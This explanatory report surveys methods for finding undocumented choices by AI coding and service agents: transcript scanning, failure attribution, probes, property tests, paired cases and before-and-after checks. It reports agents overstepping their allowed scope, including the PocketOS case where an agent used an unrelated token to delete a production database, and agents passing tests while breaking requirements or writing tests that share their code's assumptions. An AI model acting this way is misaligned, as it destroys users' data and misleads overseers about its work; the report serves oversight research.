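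The wording of the question affects the result. Transluce warns that a model asked to compare two transcripts is likely to report a difference even if there is no valid one. It is safer to ask the same factual question about each transcript, such as "Which rows did the agent remove, and at which step?", and compare the answers. Dubois and colleagues recommend making the model cite the relevant passages, because models sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. They also suggest including an "other" category, which can reveal patterns nobody had thought to look for.

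A model reading a transcript also has to distinguish options the agent explored from those it adopted. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026), which looks for contradictions in models' reasoning, includes an instruction to separate exploratory reasoning from conclusions. Without such an instruction, the model could report the suggestion in step 10 as something the agent had carried out.

Long transcripts often have to be split or shortened, which can remove evidence of a decision. Tang and colleagues kept developers' messages whole but cut the middle out of long agent turns, leaving as little as 500 characters per turn in very long sessions. This suited a study of developers' objections, but in a search for decisions, the removed text might contain the agent's only mention of an alternative.

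Another approach is to look for decisions while the agent is still working. *Experiments on agent decision observability* describes a prototype that asks the model, roughly every six events, whether it has made a decision, then groups the related records under a short description. Its developer has not tested it on sessions of more than 1,000 records, and the extra questions add cost and delay.

### How much model readers miss

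Mohl and colleagues provide some of the most useful accuracy figures, although they were looking for faults in benchmarks. They wrote four scanners and ran each with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. People then graded 742 transcripts. The figures below are adjusted for how the team chose those transcripts.

| Problem | Recall, GPT-5.4 | Recall, Sonnet 4.6 | Recall, either model | Precision, either model |
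|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could see the answer | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Unclear requirements for the answer | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| The agent could guess the answer | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| A tool or the test environment failed | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.15 |

The second row is the closest to gaps in an instruction because it covers missing details such as units, precision and scope. Each model alone missed more than half of these cases. Counting a flag from either model raised recall to 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.89), but about seven in ten of those flags were wrong.

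Some errors came from missing context. In one benchmark, agents were supposed to install the software they needed, but GPT-5.4 often flagged the missing packages as a fault. A model searching for decisions would similarly need the project rules and written policies, or it would report authorised choices as gaps. Mohl and colleagues did not try to maximise their scanners' performance, and they regard the results as a reasonable lower bound.

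The choice of model can matter as much as the prompt. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* found that Claude Haiku 4.5 returned answers in the right format but had low recall, especially for subtle inconsistencies. Dubois and colleagues advise repeating the whole validation whenever the model changes.

### Locating the decisive step

Related research looks for the step that caused a run to fail. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) define the decisive step as the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed.

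The method first links the steps of a run. Some links come from the format, such as a tool request and its result, and others from content, such as a calculation that uses an earlier value. A model then lists suspicious steps and traces each one back to its sources and forward to its effects. Finally, it judges which correction would have turned the failure into a success. For long runs, the model receives one segment in full and summaries of the rest.

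In one example, several agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. At step 12, they retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, an agent left that film out and included the eleventh-place film, and at step 19 the agents answered five instead of six. The method traced the wrong answer to step 16, where the agent misread correct information.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer commercial models on the same kind of problem by prompting them directly. Both teams used Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs with the decisive step marked. Deng and colleagues also used its successor, Who&When Pro.

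| Method and models | Runs | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting: GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | Who&When, short runs (about 9 steps) | 43–52% |
| Direct prompting, same models | Who&When, long runs (about 29 steps) | 25–39% |
| DeFA: GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max | Who&When, short and long runs | 49–53% |
| DeFA, same models | Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | 76–80% |

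The scores for long runs change in steps of 3.57 percentage points, which implies a test set of 28 runs, so small differences between models mean little. Scores on Who&When Pro are higher partly because the test is easier. It uses deliberately inserted errors, and every method that Deng and colleagues compared scored much higher on it.

An approximate location may be enough for a human reviewer. When Deng and colleagues gave a model the whole transcript and asked for the decisive step, its answer was exactly right in only 15–18% of the Who&When runs, but it was within three steps of the right one in 61–73%, compared with 69–72% for DeFA. A reviewer who reads a few steps on either side of the answer could therefore often do nearly as well with the simpler method.

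Another method, AgentRx, suits stated requirements. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), it has a model write rules that a correct run should follow, checks them at every step, and passes the results to a model that makes the final judgement. In Deng and colleagues' comparison, it found the exact step in 36–40% of the Who&When runs. A rule such as "no customer may disappear" would catch step 19 of the merge, but only if someone thought of the rule beforehand.

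All these scores depend on people agreeing on which step caused the failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes such labels as costly and often ambiguous. The methods also need a known failure to explain, but the merge passed its tests and looked like a success. They become useful once someone notices the 300 missing customers and wants to trace the loss.

### Estimating what the search missed

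Checking only the flagged sessions can't show how many decisions the search missed. Someone also has to read a random sample of the unflagged ones. If F is the number of flagged sessions, U the number of unflagged ones, and *a* and *b* the shares of each sample that contained a real undocumented decision, then

recall ≈ F*a* / (F*a* + U*b*)

Suppose a team searches 1,000 sessions and the model reader flags 120. A reviewer reads 60 of the flagged sessions and confirms an undocumented decision in 36, or 60%. The reviewer also reads 100 of the 880 unflagged sessions and finds an undocumented decision in four, or 4%. Applying these rates to all the sessions gives an estimated 72 flagged sessions with an undocumented decision and about 35 missed ones, for a recall of 67%.

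The estimate depends heavily on those four sessions, because each session in the unflagged sample stands for 8.8 others. A 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 100 runs from about 1.6% to 9.8%, which means between 14 and 87 missed sessions and a recall between 45% and 84%, even before allowing for uncertainty about the flagged group. Mohl and colleagues recommend about 100 confirmed cases for a usable estimate of recall. If one session in ten contained a case, a reviewer would have to read about 1,000 randomly chosen sessions to find that many, so the team read a higher share of flagged transcripts and reweighted the results.

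Finding nothing in the sample doesn't prove that nothing is there. To rule out a rate of *q* or more with 95% confidence, a reviewer who notices a share *s* of the real cases has to read *n* sessions, where

(1 − *qs*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For a rate of 5% and a reviewer who notices 80% of cases, the sample size *n* is about 75. For a model reader that detects only half of cases at the same rate, *n* is about 120. Both match the sample sizes that Mohl and colleagues calculated.

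The reviewers should not know which sessions the search flagged. Dubois and colleagues recommend this blinding, but the people who graded Mohl and colleagues' test set could see the scanners' output, which may have influenced them. Reviewers should also have the diff as well as the transcript, or they will miss the same silent choices that the model reader misses. The search can overlook decisions in a session it flags, so a team that wants to count decisions rather than sessions must also read its flagged sample in full.

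### What reasoning text can establish

If the agent writes, before its script drops the rows, that it could match them on name and telephone number, the reviewer knows that it considered an alternative. This doesn't prove that the agent rejected the alternative because of inconsistent spelling.

Two experiments from 2023, both cited by Dubois and colleagues, explain the caution. Turpin and colleagues biased models with a prompt in which the correct answer to every example was option A, and the models' explanations did not mention the bias. Lanham and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, inserted mistakes into a model's reasoning or reworded it, then checked whether the final answer changed. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied widely between tasks.

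Both experiments used models that are now several generations old and questions with known answers, so their rates can't be applied to a current agent choosing how to merge two files. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* is more recent, but its scanner checks whether the written reasoning contradicts itself, and the scanner's instructions forbid claims about the model's internal processes. It can therefore miss reasoning that is consistent but omits the real cause of a decision.

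An agent's silence about a choice is weaker evidence of how it decided than an explicit statement. The merge agent never discussed which row to keep for each customer, yet its script keeps the latest one. The agent may have compared the options without writing them down or followed a common habit, or the harness may have saved only a summary of its reasoning. The choice matters just as much to the manager in each case. The reviewer should write "no alternative found in the transcript" rather than "the agent did not consider one", because the transcript supports only the first claim.

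### Evidence from inside the model

As a language model reads or writes, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from these activations. Interpretability researchers use probes and other methods to try to identify concepts that a model represents but may not express.

Zheng and colleagues used probes to look for the decisive step in failed runs. They gave each transcript to one of seven small open models and saved its activations at the end of every step. A probe then gave each step a score,

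*s*(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *b*

where *x* is the list of activations, rescaled to a common range, and *w* and *b* are values learned from runs with a marked decisive step. The step with the highest score was the prediction.

For Qwen 7B, the probe found the exact decisive step in 47.6% of the short runs, compared with 14.3% for the best of three prompting methods. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about the failure that they don't express in their answers. However, only the probe was trained on labelled examples, so some of the gain may come from that training. The larger commercial models also did better with prompting alone. GPT-5.6 Terra found the decisive step in 52.4% of the short runs, and Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3% of the long runs, where the best probe reached 28.6%.

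The probes also used activations from a model judging a finished transcript, not from the agent while it worked. Even a successful prediction therefore gives no evidence about what the agent represented when it made an undocumented decision.

None of the studies described here has detected undisclosed engineering choices from a model's activations. To test this approach, researchers would need activations saved while an agent worked, which they can get from open models but not as customers of Claude Code or Codex. They would also need sessions with independently labelled decisions, including undisclosed ones, and a separate set of projects for testing. A probe might then show that the agent's activations represented the fact that email addresses were missing. Showing that the agent had also considered keeping those customers would require a further test, because a model can represent a fact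 without using it in a decision.

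## Testing behaviour to expose unrecorded choices

An agent can make a choice without recording it, but the choice still affects what the software does. A tester can therefore look for it by running the software, without knowing how the agent reasoned. Every test needs an oracle, a rule for deciding whether the observed behaviour is acceptable. Defining the oracle is the hard part of testing judgement calls, because the instruction often doesn't specify the right behaviour.

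| Test | What the tester does | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Property test | Runs the software on many inputs | A general rule that should hold for all of them |
| Repeated generation | Has agents carry out the same instruction several times and compares the results | No rule for correctness, only one for when two results count as the same |
| Paired cases | Changes one fact in a request and compares the decisions | The owner's view of whether that fact should matter |
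| Before-and-after check | Compares the system's state before and after a task | A list of required and permitted changes |

### A rule for every customer

A property test for the merge script could require every customer in the input to appear either in the merged file or in a list of rejected rows. To check this, the tester has to know which rows belong to the same customer, without relying on the script's own method of matching email addresses. Invented data solves the problem. The tester makes up some customers, gives each a number in an extra column that the script copies, and writes one to three rows for each. After the run, two lines of Python compare the sets of numbers:

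```
missing = customers_in - customers_out - customers_rejected
assert not missing
```

The test fails if the data includes a customer with no email address. For the manager's real files, the tester can ask for a list that pairs each removed row with the row that now represents that customer. Each of the 1,200 duplicates has a matching row. The other 300 removed rows break the rule because the script never matched them to anything and doesn't list them as rejected.

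This rule is useful even if the manager has not decided what should happen to those customers. The script may keep them, match them by telephone number or reject them, as long as it doesn't lose them silently.

The test data has to include unusual cases, and adding them deliberately is safer than relying on random generation. In the real files, 3% of rows lack an email address. If a tester generated 50 rows at random with the same rate, there would be a 22% chance that every row had an address, and the test could pass without covering the missing-address case.

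Other rules are needed to expose other choices. The rule "every date in the output also appears in the input" catches code that substitutes today's date. A test with two invented relatives who share an email address shows whether the code matches customers on email. But code that keeps the latest row passes all these tests, because the customer is still in the output and the date came from the input. To catch that choice, someone would have to think of a rule about which details should be kept.

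### Twenty versions of the same script

Comparing independent solutions to the same request can reveal a choice that nobody thought to test. Suppose a tester gives the manager's original request to an agent in 20 fresh sessions, then runs the 20 resulting scripts on the same files. Twelve scripts drop the rows without an email address, five keep them, and three stop with an error. The request evidently didn't specify what to do with these rows, and the tester now has three realistic alternatives and an input that distinguishes them.

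The split shows what the model tends to do, not what the manager wants, so the most common result isn't necessarily the right one. The tester also needs to check the three errors, since a script may have stopped deliberately to avoid losing data or simply crashed. Finally, the tester needs a rule for when two results count as the same. Otherwise, scripts whose results differ only in column order would be counted as separate choices.

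Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, used this kind of comparison to decide when a model should ask a question before coding. Their method has four steps:

1. A model writes some test inputs, and a program varies them, for example by adding 1 to a number or deleting a field from a record.
2. The model writes several solutions to the same request.
3. The program runs the solutions on the same inputs. If any outputs differ, it treats the request as ambiguous.
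4. The model compares the differing solutions and writes questions for the user, whose answers it adds to the request before generating the final code.

For a request to sort a list, some solutions might use ascending order and others descending, which leads to the question of which order the user wants. In a trial where ten people answered such questions, GPT-4's success rate on a set of short Python tasks rose from 70.96% to 80.80%.

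That figure measures the final code, not how many open choices the comparison found. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) similarly criticises work on ClarifyGPT and two related systems for showing little about which kinds of ambiguity models find hard to recognise. The related systems are TiCoder, which uses tests to establish what users want, and ClarifyCoder, which trains a model to ask questions.

Asking a model whether a request is ambiguous works poorly. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026), models given both clear and ambiguous versions of requirements identified the ambiguous ones with only about 50% precision. If there were equal numbers of each, a model could match that by calling every request ambiguous. Comparing solutions at least gives the reviewer a specific input and two different results to examine.

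Comparing outputs can still raise false alarms, because a bug in one solution also makes them differ. Agreement is harder to interpret. Mu and colleagues assume that solutions behave alike when the request is clear and differently when it is unclear. But the same model writes all the solutions and tends to make the same choices in each. If all 20 scripts used the pandas grouping function that skips empty values, all 20 would drop the 300 customers, even though the request doesn't mention them.

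Using models from several developers and rewording the request both help, but different models may have learned the same conventions from the same public code. When all the solutions agree, the tester should therefore check whether the instruction requires the shared behaviour.

### How many runs it takes

As with a sample of transcripts, a small number of runs may miss a rare choice. If an agent makes it with probability *q* in each independent run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

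1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If an agent makes a choice in 5% of runs, a tester has only a 64% chance of seeing it in 20 runs. A 95% chance requires at least 59 runs (ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4).

| How often the agent makes the choice | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

For the merge, each run has to be a new session that writes a new script, because running one finished script 59 times on the same file would normally give the same answer each time. For the refund service, a run is one request. The test also has to be able to detect the choice when it occurs, and the runs have to use an input that can trigger it. For example, runs on a file with complete email addresses would never expose the dropped customers.

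### Changing one fact about a customer

The shop's refund policy allows exceptions for late returns where circumstances justify them, but doesn't mention how long someone has been a customer. To test whether the agent considers this, the shop can write 200 late-return requests and submit two versions of each, with payments switched off. The versions differ only in the customer's tenure, which is eight years in one and two months in the other.

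Suppose the agent approves 124 of the 200 requests from long-standing customers (62%) and 96 of the 200 from new ones (48%). The difference is 14 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval for it is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two approval rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of requests. This gives a range of about 4 to 24 points. Zero lies outside the range, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. With only 20 requests in each group, the same approval rates would have a margin of about 31 points either way, and the shop could conclude very little.

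The formula treats the two groups as unrelated, which usually makes the interval too wide for matched requests. A better analysis uses only the pairs in which the decisions differ. Suppose that in 48 pairs only the long-standing customer got a refund, and in 20 pairs only the new one did. The difference is still 28 out of 200, or 14 points, but its standard error is

√(48 + 20 − 28²/200) / 200 ≈ 0.040

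and the interval narrows to about 6 to 22 points.

The 20 pairs that went the other way show that the agent's decisions also vary by chance. The test supports the claim that tenure affects refunds across the service as a whole, but it can't establish that tenure decided any particular refund.

The test also cannot show whether the difference is wrong. If a manager had told the agent to be generous to loyal customers, the shop would expect a difference. Without such an instruction, the agent has filled a gap in the policy, and the owner has to decide whether a customer's tenure is a valid circumstance.

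If testers try 20 facts that have no effect, about one will probably produce a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, so a surprising result needs a second test with new requests. The changed fact should also be the only difference between the cases being compared. If a test compares an eight-year customer with a new one, but the first has 40 past orders and the second has one, the agent may be responding to the orders.

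### Comparing the system before and after

Agents can also change things that don't appear in their answers. For a before-and-after check, the tester makes a copy of the system, records the state of every file and database row that matters, runs the task and records the state again. If *C* is the set of things that changed, the check passes when

required changes ⊆ *C* ⊆ permitted changes

The merge requires only one change, the creation of a new file, and the tester may permit nothing else. If the agent also deletes the two original files to tidy the folder, both deletions appear in *C*, even if the work report omits them. For a refund, the tester might permit one payment for one order and one entry in that customer's file.

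The comparison covers only the systems that the tester recorded. It misses passwords that the agent read and changes that the agent undid before finishing, so the tester should also keep the list of commands. A check that looks only at which files changed would accept a new customer file with 300 people missing, so the merge needs the property test too.

### UnderSpecBench

Ji and colleagues used state checks to build UnderSpecBench, a July 2026 benchmark that measures what agents do with incomplete instructions. It has 69 families of server and software maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old branch, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each family is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or a tool's documented behaviour.

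Within a family, only the instruction changes, so the benchmark works like a large set of paired cases. The instruction varies in three features:

| Feature | Levels | Clearest or safest level | Vaguest or riskiest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 4 | States the action in full | Leaves out the context and hints at a production system |
| Target | 4 | Gives the object's full, unique name | Uses a phrase such as "the old one", which fits several objects |
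| Blast radius (how far the damage could spread) | 2 | Contained, with little impact | Shared or production system, where nobody can undo a mistake |

This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in total. Ji and colleagues wrote the clearest version of each task by hand and made the other 31 by replacing parts of its text.

Each task has a handwritten oracle that lists the objects the agent should change and those it must leave untouched. A program compares the state before and after the run, including files, command logs and effects on services. A run is a safe success if the agent performed the intended action and nothing more. It is an overstep if the agent acted on a wrong target or went beyond the necessary scope.

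The five configurations combine three agent products with three models. In the next table, the first three numeric columns are percentages of all scored runs. The last column is calculated from the first two and covers only the runs in which the agent acted.

| Configuration | Safe success | Overstep | Asked a question | Overstep, if the agent acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% | 58% |
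| OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% | 56% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% | 56% |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% | 56% |
| Codex with Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 68% |

The last column shows that the paper's headline range of 55.8% to 67.8% covers only runs in which the agent acted, although the abstract describes it as covering all runs. Codex, for example, overstepped in 32.6% of all runs and acted without overstepping in 15.5%, so its rate is 32.6 / (15.5 + 32.6) = 67.8%. Agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs.

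DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes and the most oversteps because it acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked a question. A benchmark that counted only completed tasks would have rewarded this behaviour.

The next table compares the lowest and highest level of each feature across all five configurations. The last three columns cover only runs in which the agent acted. A run can have both a wrong target and excess scope.

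| Feature | Agent acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Excess scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent, clearest to vaguest | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Target, clearest to vaguest | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Blast radius, small to large | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

A vague target did by far the most harm. Agents usually picked a plausible object they found in the environment instead of asking which one the user meant. They did ask more often as the target became vaguer, possibly because several visible candidates are easy to ask about. A larger blast radius made almost no difference to whether they acted. This test is weaker because blast radius has only two levels, but an agent that weighed the consequences should have become more cautious.

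The harness affected how often agents asked questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked one in 31.8% of runs in the Codex harness but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by providing a tool for it, but they did not test this.

How often agents exceeded the scope also depended on the type of system. They did so in 14.4% of runs on tasks such as managing issue lists, 59.8% on deployment and network traffic, and 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring. In the last two groups, a change to one shared setting can affect many services. Ji and colleagues treat the highest figure as a trend rather than a precise estimate because it comes from few tasks.

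### The PocketOS deletion

Ji and colleagues cite the PocketOS deletion as a real example of the problem. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car-rental companies, and the details come mainly from its founder, Jer Crane.

According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a routine task when it found mismatched credentials. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database and its backups, in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.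 Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later restored the data, apparently in full.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. An agent's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of the cause. Ji and colleagues attribute the incident to an instruction whose scope was not enforced. But Crane says nobody had asked for a deletion, so the closest category is an action beyond scope.

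A before-and-after check on a copy of the system could have caught the behaviour, but only if the copy had included a production volume and a token with the same permissions. Crane did not know what the token could do, so a copy based on his understanding might not have reproduced the danger.

### Requirements that users take for granted

UnderSpecBench has one correct action for each task. To test whether an agent meets expectations that users leave unstated, the tester first has to turn those expectations into rules. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) does this for 205 tasks on a simulated iPhone.

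In one task, the user wants to share a colleague's AirPods, one earbud each, and listen to a podcast. Stereo can send different sound to each earbud, so the agent also has to switch to mono. It should centre the balance too, because the user's setting favours the right ear. The user mentions neither setting, but the agent can find both on the phone. The oracle checks that the colleague's AirPods are connected, mono is on, the balance is near the centre and the podcast is still playing.

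Two experts had to agree with each scenario's author that users would share the expectation and that an agent could discover it. A company could adapt this by asking several people who know the business whether a merge is allowed to drop customers, before anyone writes a test. Those people may still disagree with the owner. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also acknowledge that their expectations may not hold across cultures and age groups.

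Of the sixteen models tested, GPT-5.2-pro did best. It met every criterion in 48.3% of the tasks and an average of 72.7% of the criteria per task, so many of its failures were partial. In 156 partly successful runs across all the models, agents often acted without looking for relevant context, or turned on the main feature without the settings it depended on.

These rates don't estimate how often agents fail in everyday use. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The agents also couldn't ask the user anything, though asking may be the best response to an unstated requirement.

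### When passing tests prove little

A test suite can also miss requirements that the instruction does state. *TestJack* examined 4,487 agent solutions that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks and found that 1,545 (34.4%) broke a task requirement. Counting these as failures lowers the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. The share of passing solutions that broke a requirement ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, which had only 28 passing solutions. The share was 43.5% on DeepSWE, which Wang and Zhang used for SatisFix, so some of the successes they counted may also have broken requirements.

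In one task, the program had to produce a compressed file smaller than another. The agent's code cut the file to one byte less than the other's length. The tests passed because they compared only the two lengths, but the result was no longer a valid compressed file.

TestJack has an AI agent write new tests for requirements that a solution may have missed. It keeps a test only if the benchmark's reference solution passes. A second agent then checks that the prompt really requires the tested behaviour. Both checks are necessary because of how the three sets of behaviour relate:

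*B*(tests) ⊆ *B*(prompt) ⊆ *B*(reference solution)

The original tests check only part of what the prompt requires. The reference solution meets every requirement but also reflects choices its author made freely, so a test based only on it could reject a solution for making a different, permitted choice. The verdicts still depend on how the two agents read the prompt.

TestJack discards tests that enforce choices the instruction leaves open, but a reviewer looking for undocumented decisions should keep them. A test exposes an open choice if it passes on one reasonable solution and fails on another, and nothing in the instruction explains the difference.

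Most projects have no reference solution, but an older version of the program or a few examples that the owner has approved can serve instead. Another of TestJack's steps, running the tests on the code as it was before the change, works in any project. Tests that already pass on the old code may protect older features, but they don't show that the change works.

### Tests by the same agent

When an agent writes tests for its own code, the tests can rest on the same assumptions as the code. A Cursor user who reviewed work by the coding model Composer 2.5 calls this "oracle capture" in the forum post *Coding behavioral anti-patterns observed from composer2.5 implementation work*. The post reports one person's observations without measurements, but it makes two practical suggestions: finding out where each expected result came from, and checking that the test rejects a deliberately wrong version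 of the program.

For the merge, the tester could change the script to lose every tenth customer and rerun the tests. If the tests still pass, they can't detect missing customers. The manager should set, or at least approve, the rule that every customer must be accounted for. A second agent that sees only the request is more independent than the first, but it may also treat rows without an email address as rubbish.

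### Test settings and model updates

Tests that more closely resemble the real system give more useful results, but they also let the agent do more damage. UnderSpecBench runs agents in isolated containers with real copies of lightweight tools such as Git, and replaces heavier services with imitations that return the same kinds of messages and errors. Nobody is available to clarify ambiguous phrases such as "the old one". In *Implicit Intelligence*, Claude Opus 4.5 simulates a phone. The simulation gave consistent results in 98.6% of repeated trials, but a real phone may behave differently.

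The shop can test its refund service with real past requests, removing personal details and changing one fact at a time. Requests written from scratch are likely to be tidier than what customers send, and may leave out the combinations of facts that make a decision difficult. The test should use the same prompt, policy, model and tools as the live service, with only the payment simulated.

A finished merge script keeps its rules until someone edits it, although new data may trigger a rule that had no effect before. The refund agent's decisions can change whenever the model, prompt or policy changes, and a newer model is not always better. In Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's test, GPT-5 passed 44.9% of the tasks, GPT-5.1 20.5% and GPT-5.2 33.7%. Task selection may explain part of the drop. They name GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but not GPT-5.1, among the models used for the final selection, and a task may have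 been kept because one of those models passed it.

The shop should save its test requests and rerun them after every such change, along with the property tests and state checks. It should compare the paired results as well as the overall approval rate. Before an update, the agent in the tenure test approved 220 of 400 requests, 124 from long-standing customers and 96 from new ones. If it approved 110 from each group afterwards, the total would be the same, but the agent would have stopped favouring long-standing customers.
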